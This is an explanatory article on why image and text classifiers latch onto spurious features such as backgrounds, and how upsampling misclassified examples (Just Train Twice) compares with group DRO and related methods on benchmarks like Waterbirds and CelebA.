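# Training networks to learn different features: disagreement losses compared with upsampling of misclassified examples

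## The problem: several features fit the same labels

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal they show. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise its average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Researchers call this ordinary procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The network can lower its loss by using any property of the input that predicts the labels, whether or not the designer intended it to. When two properties predict the labels about equally well, factors other than the labels determine which one the network uses, and the classifier can fail badly on new data where the two properties indicate different labels.

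Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. Just Train Twice trains a network, then runs a second round of training that repeats the labelled examples the first network got wrong. The other kind trains several classifiers with a disagreement loss, which penalises them for giving the same answers on unlabelled data. Whether either can work depends on what the data contain.

### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

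Suppose a designer wants a classifier that tells cows from camels, and has 1,000 labelled photographs, half of each animal. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to motivate its method, though the counts here are illustrative. The animal is the *intended feature*, the one the designer wants the classifier to use. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in these photographs but not in the setting where the classifier will be used.

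If animal and background agree on 950 of the 1,000 photographs and conflict on the other 50, the correlation is *partial*, and if they agree on all 1,000, it is *complete*. The labelled photographs are the *source data*. The *target data* come from the place where the designer will use the classifier, for example from a camera at the edge of a desert, and usually have no labels.

| Group | Source data, partial correlation | Source data, complete correlation | Target data | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
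|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 500 | 300 | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 500 | 300 | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

A *group* is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. The 50 labelled photographs of a cow on sand or a camel on grass are *counterexamples*, because their backgrounds point to the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would still get 95% of the partially correlated photographs right, but it would get every counterexample wrong. To expose such failures, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of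 zero.

How much the failure lowers target accuracy depends on how often animal and background conflict in the desert camera's photographs. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *mix rate* as the share of target inputs on which at least two features point to different labels. In the table, 400 of the 1,000 target photographs are conflicts, so the mix rate is 0.4 and the background-only classifier has a target accuracy of 60%. The designer would normally not know the mix rate, because counting the conflicts requires labels.

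### Underspecification

With complete correlation between animal and background, four rules built from these two features fit the labels. No labelled photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, so a classifier can give either answer to each without making an error on the source data. One rule follows the animal and another follows the background. A third answers "cow" if there is a cow or grass, and a fourth answers "cow" only if there are both. Real photographs have many more properties, and the number of rules that fit grows with them.

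This situation is called underspecification, a term that machine learning researchers commonly trace to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. According to the summary in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), the models were similarly accurate on data like the training data, but their accuracy varied widely on data from elsewhere.

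Lee and colleagues state the idea formally. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, p the distribution of the source data, and L_p(f) the risk of a function f, meaning its expected loss on examples drawn from p. For a small number ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal set is

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }.

The set contains every function that does well on the source distribution, including on new examples from it. If the loss is the error rate, all four cow-and-camel rules have a risk of 0 under complete correlation, so they belong to the set even at ε = 0. Under partial correlation, the background rule has a risk of 0.05 and the two mixed rules have a risk of 0.025 each, so only the animal rule remains once ε drops below 0.025. The 50 counterexamples, a twentieth of the data, therefore contain the information the designer needs.

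The near-optimal set is far too large to search directly, so Lee and colleagues treat two of its functions as the same if they give the same prediction on every input in an unlabelled target set. Functions can then be compared by their finite lists of predictions. The four rules give four different lists on the 1,000 desert photographs. On a target set with no conflicts, they would all give the same list, so we could not use those photographs to tell the rules apart.

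Engineers usually choose between models by holding back part of the labelled data and keeping the model that scores best on it. This does not work under complete correlation, because every rule in the near-optimal set scores about the same on the held-out data. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such data cannot select the model that will do well elsewhere without further assumptions. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help either. Nor would a general preference for some features over others, because the right choice depends on the task. Shape should take priority over colour and texture when the label is a bird in a street scene, while the opposite may be sensible for traffic signs.

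The problem also occurs in data that wasn't designed to show it. In a well-known collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a chest drain, a thin tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier can use the drain to predict the diagnosis, but this doesn't help with patients who haven't been treated yet. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained classifier had an AUC of 0.904 for patients with a drain and 0.717 for those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

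### Simplicity bias

The outcome of training is fairly predictable despite underspecification, because networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

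Their best-known test uses composite images, each with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph always a car; in the other the digit is a one and the photograph a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digit is much simpler. To find out which half a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of every test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image. Replacing the photographs had no effect on the predictions of four standard architectures, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since one of the four architectures told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024)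 later paired all ten digits with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and found the same preference, with the network's test predictions matching the digit about 99% of the time.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one hidden layer. Of the d input coordinates, one separates the classes with a single threshold, another needs two thresholds, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the one-threshold coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the two-threshold coordinate, which have barely moved from their starting values.

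Shah and colleagues' most worrying experiment for partial correlation used synthetic data in which one coordinate was simple but could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the others was more complex but could predict all of them. The background in the partially correlated cow photographs also predicts 95% of the labels. Networks trained on the complex coordinates alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the simple coordinate was included, the networks relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had fitted most of the training points that the simple coordinate got wrong without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds beyond synthetic data.

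Training several networks from different random starting points usually does not produce one that uses the intended feature. Changing the starting parameters does not change the number of linear pieces a feature needs, which is a property of the data. On the datasets of Shah and colleagues, groups of independently trained networks still used none of the complex features. Lee and colleagues trained two such networks on bird photographs in which the background matched the label completely. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 7.0% for a single network and 50% for random guessing. Using a few target labels to choose the better network raised it only to 36.0%.

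This is in slight tension with the finding that random seeds make a large difference on new data. Teney and colleagues also cite an account of ensembles (groups of networks whose predictions one combines) in which different starting points do lead networks to different features. The most likely explanation draws on Shah and colleagues, who suggest that ensembles gain by combining several simple features, such as colour and texture. A change of seed may then move a network from one simple feature to another, but rarely to a complex one. Daniels and colleagues similarly say that ensemble members often end up alike when the network's built-in preferences strongly favour one solution.

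### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on the problem use the same few datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds are in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues also adapted CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Their third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of negation words ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), which often appear in contradictions. The table shows the accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with ordinary training.

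| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

All three correlations are partial, and in each dataset the smallest group makes up roughly 1% of the training examples. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the *training* examples in every group correctly, so the figures in the last column are low because the networks failed to generalise from the counterexamples. The bias is also milder than with the composite images. A classifier that used the background alone would score zero on waterbirds on land, so the networks, which scored 60.0%, had learned something about the birds.

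After one pass through the Waterbirds data, a network trained in the ordinary way classified only 7.1% of the training examples in its worst group correctly, but after 300 passes it classified all of them correctly, as we would expect if the network learns the background early and fits the counterexamples later.

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, a mix rate of 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues balanced these sets to get reliable measurements for the rare groups, and they warn that a designer who splits off validation data at random would not have this balance. Methods that tune their settings on the balanced validation set therefore have help that may be missing in practice.

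For complete correlation, researchers use the composite MNIST-CIFAR images and altered versions of the three datasets above, with "-CC" added to their names. Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC by deleting all of the some 240 counterexample photographs from the source data and using the original validation set as unlabelled target data. The 7.0% for a single network and the 34.8% for a pair come from this dataset. The set-up was not identical to that of Sagawa and colleagues, but the fall from 60.0% to 7.0% gives an idea of how much the deleted photographs had contributed.

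The same benchmark name can refer to different data. The CelebA-CC tasks of Lee and colleagues pair attributes other than hair colour and gender, for instance an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the spurious feature. Daniels and colleagues keep hair colour and gender, and their source data contains only blond women and dark-haired men. Their version of MultiNLI-CC merges "entailed" and "neutral" into one label. Scores on CelebA-CC or MultiNLI-CC from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

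### Two kinds of evidence

One thing in the data that could separate the animal from the background is a set of labelled counterexamples. The 50 conflicting photographs contradict the background rule, and a training procedure that gave them more weight could steer the network away from that rule. Just Train Twice is meant to do this without anyone having to identify those photographs. If the animal and background are completely correlated, the data contains no such photographs.

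The other is a set of unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict, such as the 400 desert photographs. Two classifiers that both fit the source data can give different answers on these, and a disagreement loss pushes them to do so. Because the photographs are unlabelled, they can't be used to tell which classifier the designer wants, so someone has to supply a little more information at the end. Lee and colleagues point out that the label of one cow in the desert is enough to decide between an animal classifier and a background classifier. That label would not rule out a classifier that answers "cow" whenever there is a cow or grass. Ruling that one out requires a labelled camel on grass. If the correlation is complete and the target data contain no conflicts either, neither kind of evidence exists, and the designer has to use knowledge about the task from outside the data.

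## Upsampling the examples a first network gets wrong

A person could sort 1,000 photographs of cows and camels by hand in an afternoon to find the 50 counterexamples, but CelebA has over 160,000 faces, and often nobody knows in advance which spurious feature to look for. Just Train Twice, or JTT, uses a first network's mistakes instead of hand sorting. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compares JTT with group DRO, which needs the examples sorted beforehand.

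### Training with known groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

J(θ) = max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, n_g the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ the loss on one example. The background classifier's 100% error on its worst group now counts, rather than its 5% average error.

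To minimise this objective, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group. Whenever they draw an example, they multiply its group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one. They then update the network with a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gradually gain influence.

A large network can make group DRO useless by fitting every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. With standard settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every example, raised this to 84.6%. Because small groups generalise worse, Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised the accuracy to 90.5%, and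 a wider search over settings gave 91.4%.

They also tried fixed weights, drawing examples from every group equally often. This worked nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%), but on MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly less than ordinary training. They proved that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. They also constructed a non-convex loss for which no fixed weights work. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover JTT, which also uses fixed weights.

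Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such labels are rarely available in practice.

### Just Train Twice

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the training data in the ordinary way, for T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run this network on the same data and collect the *error set* E, the examples it misclassifies.
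3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way, and discard the first.

The second network minimises the weighted objective

J(θ, E) = λ Σ_{(x,y) in E} ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_{(x,y) not in E} ℓ(x, y; θ).

Setting λ to 1 is the same as ordinary training. The method relies on networks fitting the counterexamples late in training. If the first network trains for too long, it fits them too, and the error set is empty. If it trains too briefly, its errors have little to do with the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that the second network did well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. They used group labels on a validation set to choose T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for MultiNLI.

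Suppose the first network has learned to tell cows from camels only by the background. It gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, and its error set consists of the 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass. With λ = 20, these 50 photographs become 1,000, and the new training set has 1,950. Each of the four groups now has 475 or 500 photographs, so the background is almost useless for predicting the label.

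| Rule | Accuracy on the original 1,000 | Accuracy on the new 1,950 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the animal | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the background | 95% | 48.7% |
| "Cow" if there is a cow or grass | 97.5% | 74.4% |
| "Cow" only if there are both | 97.5% | 74.4% |

A network that switched from using the background to using the animal would lower its error by only 5 percentage points on the original photographs, but by more than 51 on the new set. This does not apply when the background and the animal are completely correlated.

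### How the second network differs from the first

JTT's second network should arrive at a different solution because the first network's rule does badly on the new training set. JTT does not compare the two networks' predictions, and it places no constraint on unlabelled photographs. The second network should agree with the first on the 950 photographs the first one got right and differ on the 50 it got wrong, because the labels require both. It could also satisfy the objective by memorising the 50 repeated photographs without learning to recognise the animals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, classes the weighting of examples by a biased model's errors as "be different" supervision.

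Training on earlier mistakes is older than deep learning. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and raises the weights of the examples that the latest one misclassified. If that classifier has a weighted error of ε, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example, relative to the others, by (1 − ε)/ε. For the background classifier, ε is 0.05, so the factor is 19, which is close to the λ of 20 in the cow example. The 50 counterexamples then weigh as much as the other 950 photographs together, so the background classifier is right on exactly half of the total weight.

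AdaBoost, however, repeats this for many rounds and keeps every classifier. The final prediction is a weighted vote in which a classifier with error ε has weight ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 1.47 for the background classifier. Keeping every classifier makes sense when each one is weak but useful. JTT reweights once and discards the first network, because the designer does not want the background to influence the prediction at all.

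### Learning from Failure

A year before JTT, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) proposed training two networks side by side in *Learning from Failure*. To find out when a spurious feature does harm, they coloured the MNIST digits so that the colour matched the digit on 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on images without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature, scored 99.97%. The correlation hurt only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn. In that case, the loss on images with matching colours fell to near zero early in training, while the loss on counterexamples rose before falling.

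Learning from Failure exaggerates this pattern in one network and uses it to train the other. The first, biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, but one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The examples that the network already gets right dominate its training, which reinforces whatever feature it learned first.

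The second network minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with each example multiplied by the weight

W(x) = CE_B(x) / (CE_B(x) + CE_D(x)),

where CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network on that example. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a cow on sand a probability of 0.05 and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a cow on grass with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is only 0.04. Nam and colleagues update both networks on every small batch of examples, so the weights keep changing throughout training.

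When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, the method raised accuracy on the uncorrelated test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a type of image corruption as the spurious feature, it raised accuracy from 17.9% to 31.7%, which is still poor for ten classes. The gains depended on the special loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network scored 49.9% on the coloured digits at 99% correlation, no better than ordinary training. The full method scored 74.0%.

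JTT works even though its first network uses an ordinary loss, probably because it stops training that network early. In Learning from Failure, the biased network trains for as long as the second one, so with an ordinary loss it would eventually learn part of the intended feature too.

### Selecting the hardest examples at every step

Another method that needs no group labels for its training objective is CVaR DRO, which minimises the *conditional value at risk*. At level α, this is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. It can also be written as a maximum over weights q_1, ..., q_n that sum to one:

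CVaR_α(θ) = max_q Σ_i q_i ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ), with 0 ≤ q_i ≤ 1/(αn).

With 1,000 photographs and α = 0.05, no photograph can have a weight above 1/50. The weighted average loss is highest when the 50 photographs with the highest losses each have weight 1/50 and the other 950 have weight zero. For a classifier that relies on the background, those 50 are the counterexamples. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest group, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so lowering the CVaR gives some protection to groups that nobody has identified.

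Finding the highest losses in a large dataset at every step would be slow. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) draw a small random batch, find the highest losses within it, and update the model on those examples only. They proved that the error from using a batch instead of the full dataset shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. In their experiments, this error was negligible even for batches of about ten. The proofs are for convex losses and the experiments used linear models, so neither shows how the method behaves on a deep network.

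CVaR DRO trains only on the hard examples, whereas JTT also keeps one copy of each easier example. CVaR DRO also recomputes its set of hard examples at every step from the current state of the network, while JTT's error set stays fixed.

### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the classifier must recognise toxic online comments. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

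| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

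JTT had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods that don't use group labels in training. On average it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. But its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with ordinary training. The largest drop was on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%, where group DRO lost less than three points.

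The 72.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported, because Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. A more thorough search of settings removes most of JTT's advantage. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 85.5% and JTT 85.6%. JTT was level with ordinary training on MultiNLI and 4.1 points behind on CelebA, where results varied widely between runs. It was clearly ahead only on CivilComments, by 67.8% to 61.3%.

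JTT itself scored about as well on Waterbirds in this re-run as in the original paper, so the disagreement is about the baseline. Liu and colleagues had tried three pairs of learning rate and parameter penalty for ordinary training on Waterbirds, with a batch size of 64. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the batch size, and their best ordinary run used batches of four. The wider search probably closed the gap, so we can't safely credit JTT with the full 14 points.

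More recent comparisons still place JTT below group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports 83.8% for JTT on Waterbirds. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 71.9% for JTT, 72.4% for Learning from Failure and 76.2% for group DRO.

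### What the error set contains

In the cow example, the error set consists of exactly the 50 counterexamples. Liu and colleagues used the group labels of the real training sets to measure how close JTT comes to this. On Waterbirds, the group with the lowest accuracy is waterbirds on land, which makes up only 1.2% of the training data. The error set contained 87.5% of these photographs (its *recall*), and they made up 19.1% of the error set (its *precision*).

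The other four-fifths of the error set also matter. Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Combining these figures with the group sizes in Idrissi and colleagues (whose table swaps the names of the birds and backgrounds) gives approximate counts for each group in the error set.

| Waterbirds group | Training examples | Enrichment | Approximate number in the error set |
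|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.9 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.4 | 135 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training data. Repeating the error set still makes the background much less predictive of the label. With λ = 100, a classifier that used only the background would see its training-set accuracy fall from 95% to about 61%.

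When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They also used the true group labels to upsample only the counterexamples, the approach that follows from the cow example. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. Part of JTT's gain evidently comes from making the rare label more common, whatever the background.

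Idrissi and colleagues tested that effect alone. They sampled each class equally often, without a first network or group labels in training, and reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA, at least as good as JTT in the same experiments. The CivilComments error set also suggests a class-balancing effect. Toxic comments are about 11% of the training data, but the error set enriches every group of them more than eightfold, whichever identity the comments mention, and contains almost no non-toxic comments from any group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

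The mix of groups in the error set matters much more than the individual photographs. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. The first network seems to be useful mainly as a rough detector of groups. On MultiNLI, where it was a poor detector, JTT closed the smallest share of the gap to group DRO. The error set there contained 67.1% of the worst group's examples, but they made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

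*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) supports this reading with later results for related methods, which train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer on held-out data. The gain in worst-group accuracy depended on how much the held-out data improved the ratio of minority to majority examples. Ordinary training on data with the same ratio gave very similar results, which suggests that retraining the last layer has no special effect on bias.

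### Recomputing the error set

Unlike JTT, CVaR DRO updates its selection of high-loss examples during training, which might be expected to help. Liu and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the worst group's share of this selection varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a constant 19% in JTT's error set. At some points the selection included as few as 20% of the worst group's photographs. On CelebA, CVaR DRO's precision was slightly higher than JTT's, but with α set to the share of the smallest group, its selection covered only 13% of the worst group, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

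To isolate the effect of updating the error set, they changed JTT to replace the set every K epochs with the second network's current mistakes. They retuned all other settings for each K.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 50 | No updates (standard JTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Average | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

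Liu and colleagues don't explain why frequent updates are harmful, but the cow example suggests one explanation. Once the second network classifies the cows on sand and the camels on grass correctly, they drop out of the error set and count only once each. The background then predicts 95% of the training labels again, and the network can go back to relying on it before the next update. Slow updates avoid the problem. At K = 50 the result was slightly better than with a fixed set, though Liu and colleagues ran this test only on Waterbirds.

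## When upsampling fails

The error set, meaning the examples the first network misclassified, limits how good JTT's second network can be. The training data may contain no counterexamples. Even if it contains some, the first network may fit them, mislabelled examples may outnumber them, or the second network may memorise them. Avoiding these failures depends on good settings, and a designer needs some group labels to find them.

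### Data without counterexamples

When the background and label are completely correlated, the background rule fits all 1,000 labelled photographs of cows and camels. A first network that has learned this rule makes no errors, so the error set is empty and the second network trains on the original data. If the first network stops training early, it will misclassify some photographs, but they will all show cows on grass or camels on sand. The background rule classifies these correctly, so repeating them does not penalize it. Its loss on the new training set, measured by errors, is λ · 0 + 0 = 0 for any λ.

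Any method that only changes the weights of labelled examples also fails when a group has no labelled photographs. Even group DRO cannot help, because it has no loss to weight for that group.

Reweighting can also fail when the test data differ from the training data in ways that do not show up in the training errors. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) evaluates classifiers on Camelyon17, where they must detect tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals than the training slides. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 70.6%, group DRO 68.5% and JTT 66.3%.

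Upsampling may also fail when there are only a few counterexamples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the examples in a tiny group capture little of the group's variety, however much weight they get, and that several spurious features make the groups smaller still. Suppose the time of day also matched the label on 95% of the cow and camel photographs, independently of the background. Both features would then point to the wrong label on only two or three photographs in 1,000, and repeating those 20 times would not show the network any new animals.

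As its title indicates, the 2025 paper generates counterexamples instead of relying on ones already in the data. That could help even when animal and background are completely correlated, but a generated picture of a cow on sand still needs a label, and the existing labels do not determine whether it should be "cow" or "camel".

### A first network that learns too little or too much

JTT needs a first network that has learned the spurious feature but has not yet memorised the exceptions. Suppose the correlation is again partial, but the first network has trained so little that it guesses at random. It misclassifies about 25 of the 50 counterexamples and 475 of the other 950 photographs. With λ = 20, the new training set has 525 counterexamples, counting copies, and 9,975 other photographs. The background still matches the label 95% of the time.

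Now suppose the first network trains for so long that it memorises 40 of the 50 counterexamples. Only ten are left in the error set, and the background matches the label on 80% of the new training set, compared with 48.7% when the error set contains all 50. If the network memorises all 50, JTT is the same as ordinary training.

The best values of T on Waterbirds were between 40 and 60 epochs, while Liu and colleagues chose a single epoch for CelebA. One pass through CelebA covers as many photographs as 34 passes through Waterbirds, so the difference is smaller than the epoch counts suggest, but a designer with a new dataset can't infer the right T from either. Liu and colleagues also leave open why networks that stop early rely so consistently on the spurious feature.

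Other methods deliberately make the first network more biased, so that its errors depend less on exactly when training stops. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) lists two ways to do this: training the network with the loss function from Learning from Failure, or giving it too little capacity to learn more than the spurious feature.

Neither method is likely to help much when the spurious feature is relevant to only a few examples. In MultiNLI, negation words appear in just 7% of the training pairs. They make a contradiction much more likely, but a network that used only these words would have no basis for classifying the other 93%. The network therefore has to learn other features, and most of its errors have nothing to do with negation. This would explain why the MultiNLI error set was such a poor guide to the worst group. Group DRO scored 78.0% on this dataset, compared with 69.6% for sampling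 every group equally often. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, while group DRO can adjust its weights to the losses.

### Wrong labels

When a network classifies animals by their background, a mislabelled photograph looks like a counterexample to that rule. If someone has labelled a cow on grass "camel", the network classifies it as "cow", and the photograph is added to the set of misclassified examples.

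Suppose that 19 of the 950 photographs whose backgrounds should match the label have the wrong label. The error set then contains 69 photographs, these 19 and the 50 counterexamples. Upsampling with λ = 20 turns them into 1,380, and the other 931 bring the new training set to 2,311. Mislabelled photographs make up 380 of these, so their share rises from 1.9% to about 16%. The animal rule is right on 84% of the new set and the background rule on 40%, so the second network should still favour the animal rule. But it can then reduce its loss further only by memorising the wrong labels.

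The method backfires when more labels are wrong. Suppose that 20% of all labels are wrong, which affects 190 of the 950 ordinary photographs and 10 of the 50 counterexamples. The background rule predicts "camel" for a cow on sand, so if that cow is mislabelled "camel", the prediction matches the label. The ten mislabelled counterexamples therefore stay out of the error set, which contains 190 mislabelled ordinary photographs and 40 correctly labelled counterexamples. After upsampling, 71% of the labels in the new training set are wrong.

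*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured the effect by flipping training labels at random. The table shows worst-group test accuracy. END is the paper's own method.

| Dataset and method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
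| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

JTT's *average* accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 10.7% with 30% of the labels flipped, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The second network had apparently learned to give the wrong answer, as we would expect if most of the labels in its training set were wrong. Learning from Failure fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA with only 10% of the labels flipped, though it held up on Waterbirds. Error rates this high occur in practice. Oh and colleagues cite a finding that up to 40% of the labels in some image datasets are wrong, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, note that even the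 standard version of Waterbirds has some incorrect labels.

One remedy is to clean the error set before upsampling it. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, take the network's internal representation x of each example and measure its distance from the average representation μ_y of its labelled class y:

M(x) = √( (x − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (x − μ_y) )

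Here Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the class, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. Examples beyond a cut-off are outliers, and JTT upsamples only the rest of the error set.

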